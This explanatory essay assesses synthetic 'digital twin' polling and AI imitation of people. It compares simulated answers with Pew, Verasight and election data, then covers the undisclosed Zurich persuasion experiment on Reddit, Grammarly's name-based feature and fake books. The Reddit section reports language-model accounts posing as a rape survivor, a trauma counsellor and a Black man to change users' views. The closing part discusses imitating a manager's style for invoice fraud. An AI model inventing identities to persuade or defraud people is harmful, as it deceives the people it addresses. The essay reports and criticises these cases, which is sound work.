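The first row is what we would expect if every twin gave the most likely answer for its profile. "China benefits more" was the most common answer among real people, ahead of "both equally" at 24%. If nothing in most profiles makes another answer more likely, almost all the twins will choose it. But this can't fully explain the results, because only 23% of real people said that Canada was getting weaker. That was probably not the most common answer, so the model must also have been wrong about what people believe.

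Rare answers often disappeared. On 47% of the questions, there was at least one option that no twin chose, which never happened with the real respondents. No twin reported sleeping four hours or less a night, while 5% of real people did.

The twins were also slow to register a change in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) gives these approval ratings for Donald Trump:

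| | January, real | January, twins | April, real | April, twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 46% | 34% | 46% |
| Democrats and leaners | 6% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Republicans and leaners | 72% | 88% | 69% | 88% |

Approval had last been that high in Pew's surveys in February 2025. The twins' answers closely matched those of Democrats but missed the decline among Republicans, so in April they showed an 80-point gap between the parties when the actual gap was 64 points.

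*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the study's digital twins often exaggerated differences between groups. The Indian newspaper Patrika gives two examples in its account of the results, *AI के ‘डिजिटल ट्विन’ ने इंसानों की राय को दिया गलत अंदाजा*. In the twins' answers, 97% of Hispanic adults planned to follow the football World Cup at least somewhat, compared with 43% in reality, and 95% of Republicans were favourable to Israel, compared with 58% in reality.

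Changing the model didn't solve the problem. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) shows that when the researchers repeated the January survey with GPT-5.1, it came within five points of the real results on a partly different set of questions than Claude did. A pollster without the real results wouldn't know which model was more accurate on which question.

Both models are assistants, and their near-unanimous answers resemble the loss of variety that researchers have measured after post-training. A base model would probably have given the rare answers more often. It would be no better at estimating Trump's approval rating, because its knowledge also ends with its training data.

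The test also provides little evidence about asking a model directly for percentages. The researchers acknowledge that such estimates are generally more accurate, but they wanted complete sets of answers to break down by group, as in a real survey. Other tests of digital twins have also found systematic errors. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared twins with real people on 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies and described five kinds of distortion.

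### Fourteen Senate races

An election is a stricter test, because the result can't be in the training data if researchers record their forecasts beforehand. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, published on 18 November 2026, applies this test to 14 competitive races. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome of the comparison.

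The researchers drew 1,000 personas for each state from a detailed statistical model of its population, adjusted to fit the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then gave probabilities for each persona's vote. The researchers finalized the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day. The first row of the table shows the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

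| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 | 10 |

Much of the difference comes from the lean. Subtracting each method's average lean leaves errors of about 6 points for the synthetic forecasts and 5 for the polls. A national swing affects all 14 races at once, so the test provides much less evidence than 14 independent elections would.

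Real polls also missed in 2026. Across 27 races for senator and governor, they understated the Democratic margin by about 4 points on average, and by more than 8 in Texas and Georgia, according to Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026). The synthetic forecasts did even worse, although they already relied on real data about party identification.

The forecasts made the largest errors for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. GPT-3 had also struggled with independents.

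Verasight found that its forecasts correctly predicted the direction of most differences between groups but understated their size, whereas Pew's twins overstated it. Different methods may explain these opposite errors. Each of Pew's twins had to choose one answer, so a modest tendency in a group could become near-unanimity. Verasight averaged probabilities, so a persona could count as 60% Democratic and 40% Republican. Its personas also lacked a long list of recorded attitudes, and a model's predictions for different groups move closer together when the cues are weaker. Neither study tested this explanation.

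The subject of the question also matters. A model's training data contains many polls about presidents but very few about most other subjects. In an earlier study, Verasight built the strongest synthetic poll it could. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the poll recovered the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but failed on almost everything else and on breakdowns by group. According to *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, the company's first study had found a similar contrast, with an error of about 4 points on Trump's approval rating and poor predictions on less familiar questions.

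### Where defenders say the method fits

The boldest claims for synthetic polls have not come true. Silver Bulletin's *ai polls are fake polls* (2026) quotes a 2024 prediction by Fink, a co-founder of Aaru, that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election. The article does accept that some techniques can reproduce a survey's overall results quickly and cheaply.

Some pollsters still expect AI to replace much of their work. In FOX 13's *Polling after the 2026 midterms*, veteran pollster Matt Towery argued that models might eventually represent how people think without anyone having to ask them. The Florida station's AI-assisted model had missed the margin in the governor's race by only 0.2 points. But that model used real polls, so its success in one race is not evidence that simulated respondents would be accurate.

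The pollster Fintan Smith makes a narrower claim in Key (2026), *It's kind of like magic*. He suggests that simulated respondents could work for a routine market-research tracker but would fail when something new happens. Pew's study supports his doubt about new events, since its twins put approval at 46% twice while real approval fell. That result also counts against using simulated respondents for trackers, which exist to detect change.

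Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, sorts uses by how serious a mistake would be. Karpas reports in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026) that Novelli's team accepts simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming, but not for deciding whether a party should enter an alliance or for finding out how voters make sense of politics. Novelli also warns that models reproduce average behaviour better than outliers, who can matter a great deal in politics.

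A more promising idea is to combine simulated respondents with real ones. Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton told Key that an established framework can make an existing survey more precise in this way. One such method corrects the simulation with interviews:

estimate = average answer of all twins + average of (person's answer − twin's answer)

The second average covers only the people whom the pollster interviewed. Suppose support for the bypass is 60% among 10,000 twins. The pollster interviews 500 of the people the twins imitate, and support is 48% among those people and 60% among their twins. The correction is −12 points, so the estimate is 48%.

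The simulation's overall error cancels out, but the method saves interviews only if the twins predict which people will say yes. With a very large number of twins and the best weighting, n interviews give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) interviews without twins, where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. If ρ is 0.5, 500 interviews are as precise as about 667. If it is 0.2, they are as precise as about 521. When 98% of the twins answer a question the same way, the correlation will usually be low, and the twins will save the pollster almost no interviews.

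### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

The best-known field test of imitated voices took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on the forum without telling users.

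Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, compares three versions:

| | What the model had to work with | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human users, for comparison | – | About 3% |

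For the personalised version, another model guessed the poster's traits from their earlier Reddit posts, a practical use of author recognition. This version's success rate was only one point higher than the generic version's.

The community-aligned version is the closest to targeted imitation, since the model learned from the forum's own successful comments. It earned about half as many deltas as the other two, so sounding like the forum can't explain why the comments were persuasive. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the model's arguments, so the result doesn't show that the forum's style made the comments less persuasive.

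The comparison with human users is less reliable than the one between versions. The researchers assigned posts to the three versions at random, but people choose which posts to answer, and many write a quick remark instead of a full argument. Some of the generated comments also invented relevant personal experience, which can persuade readers however the comment is written. The accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

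According to the draft, users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated. This is evidence about ordinary readers who have no reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't show that the comments were indistinguishable from human ones. Nobody asked readers to tell them apart, and the draft reports no test with a detector trained on the models' output.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint, because their rules required users to disclose AI-generated comments. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand and advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules. It later issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and announced stricter reviews. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish the paper, so the results have not been peer-reviewed.

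### Other people's names

Commercial products have also used real people's names without asking them. Grammarly's "Expert Review" offered users AI-generated advice on their drafts, presented as inspired by particular writers, journalists and scholars. After protests in March 2026, Grammarly's parent company withdrew the feature and apologised, and the journalist Julia Angwin filed a class-action lawsuit over it.

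The dispute concerned consent and the commercial use of names. Expert Review gave editing advice and did not write prose in an expert's voice, so it is poor evidence of how well a model can imitate someone's style. It does show how little a product needs to claim a resemblance. A user who receives a suggestion under a famous editor's name can't easily check whether that editor would have made it.

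In 2023 the publishing expert Jane Friedman found several books on Amazon under her name that she hadn't written and that she believed an AI had produced. Amazon removed them after she complained publicly. Friedman thought the writing was poor, but the seller needed a name that buyers would search for, and most of them would have seen the prose only after paying.

Controlled experiments are better evidence of how easy imitation has become. In one, expert readers preferred imitations of novelists by cheaply fine-tuned models to imitations by trained writers. But those readers were comparing passages in a study, not deciding whether to trust a message or buy a book.

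Short messages probably take the least skill to imitate. A fraudulent email asking a colleague to pay an invoice only has to pass a quick reading, and AI assistants given a few samples came fairly close to real Enron employees' emails. When such a fraud succeeds, though, the sender's address and a plausible request may have mattered more than the style. A company could measure the effect of style by sending its staff harmless test emails from the same address with the same request, half in the manager's style and half in an assistant's usual prose, and comparing how many people comply.
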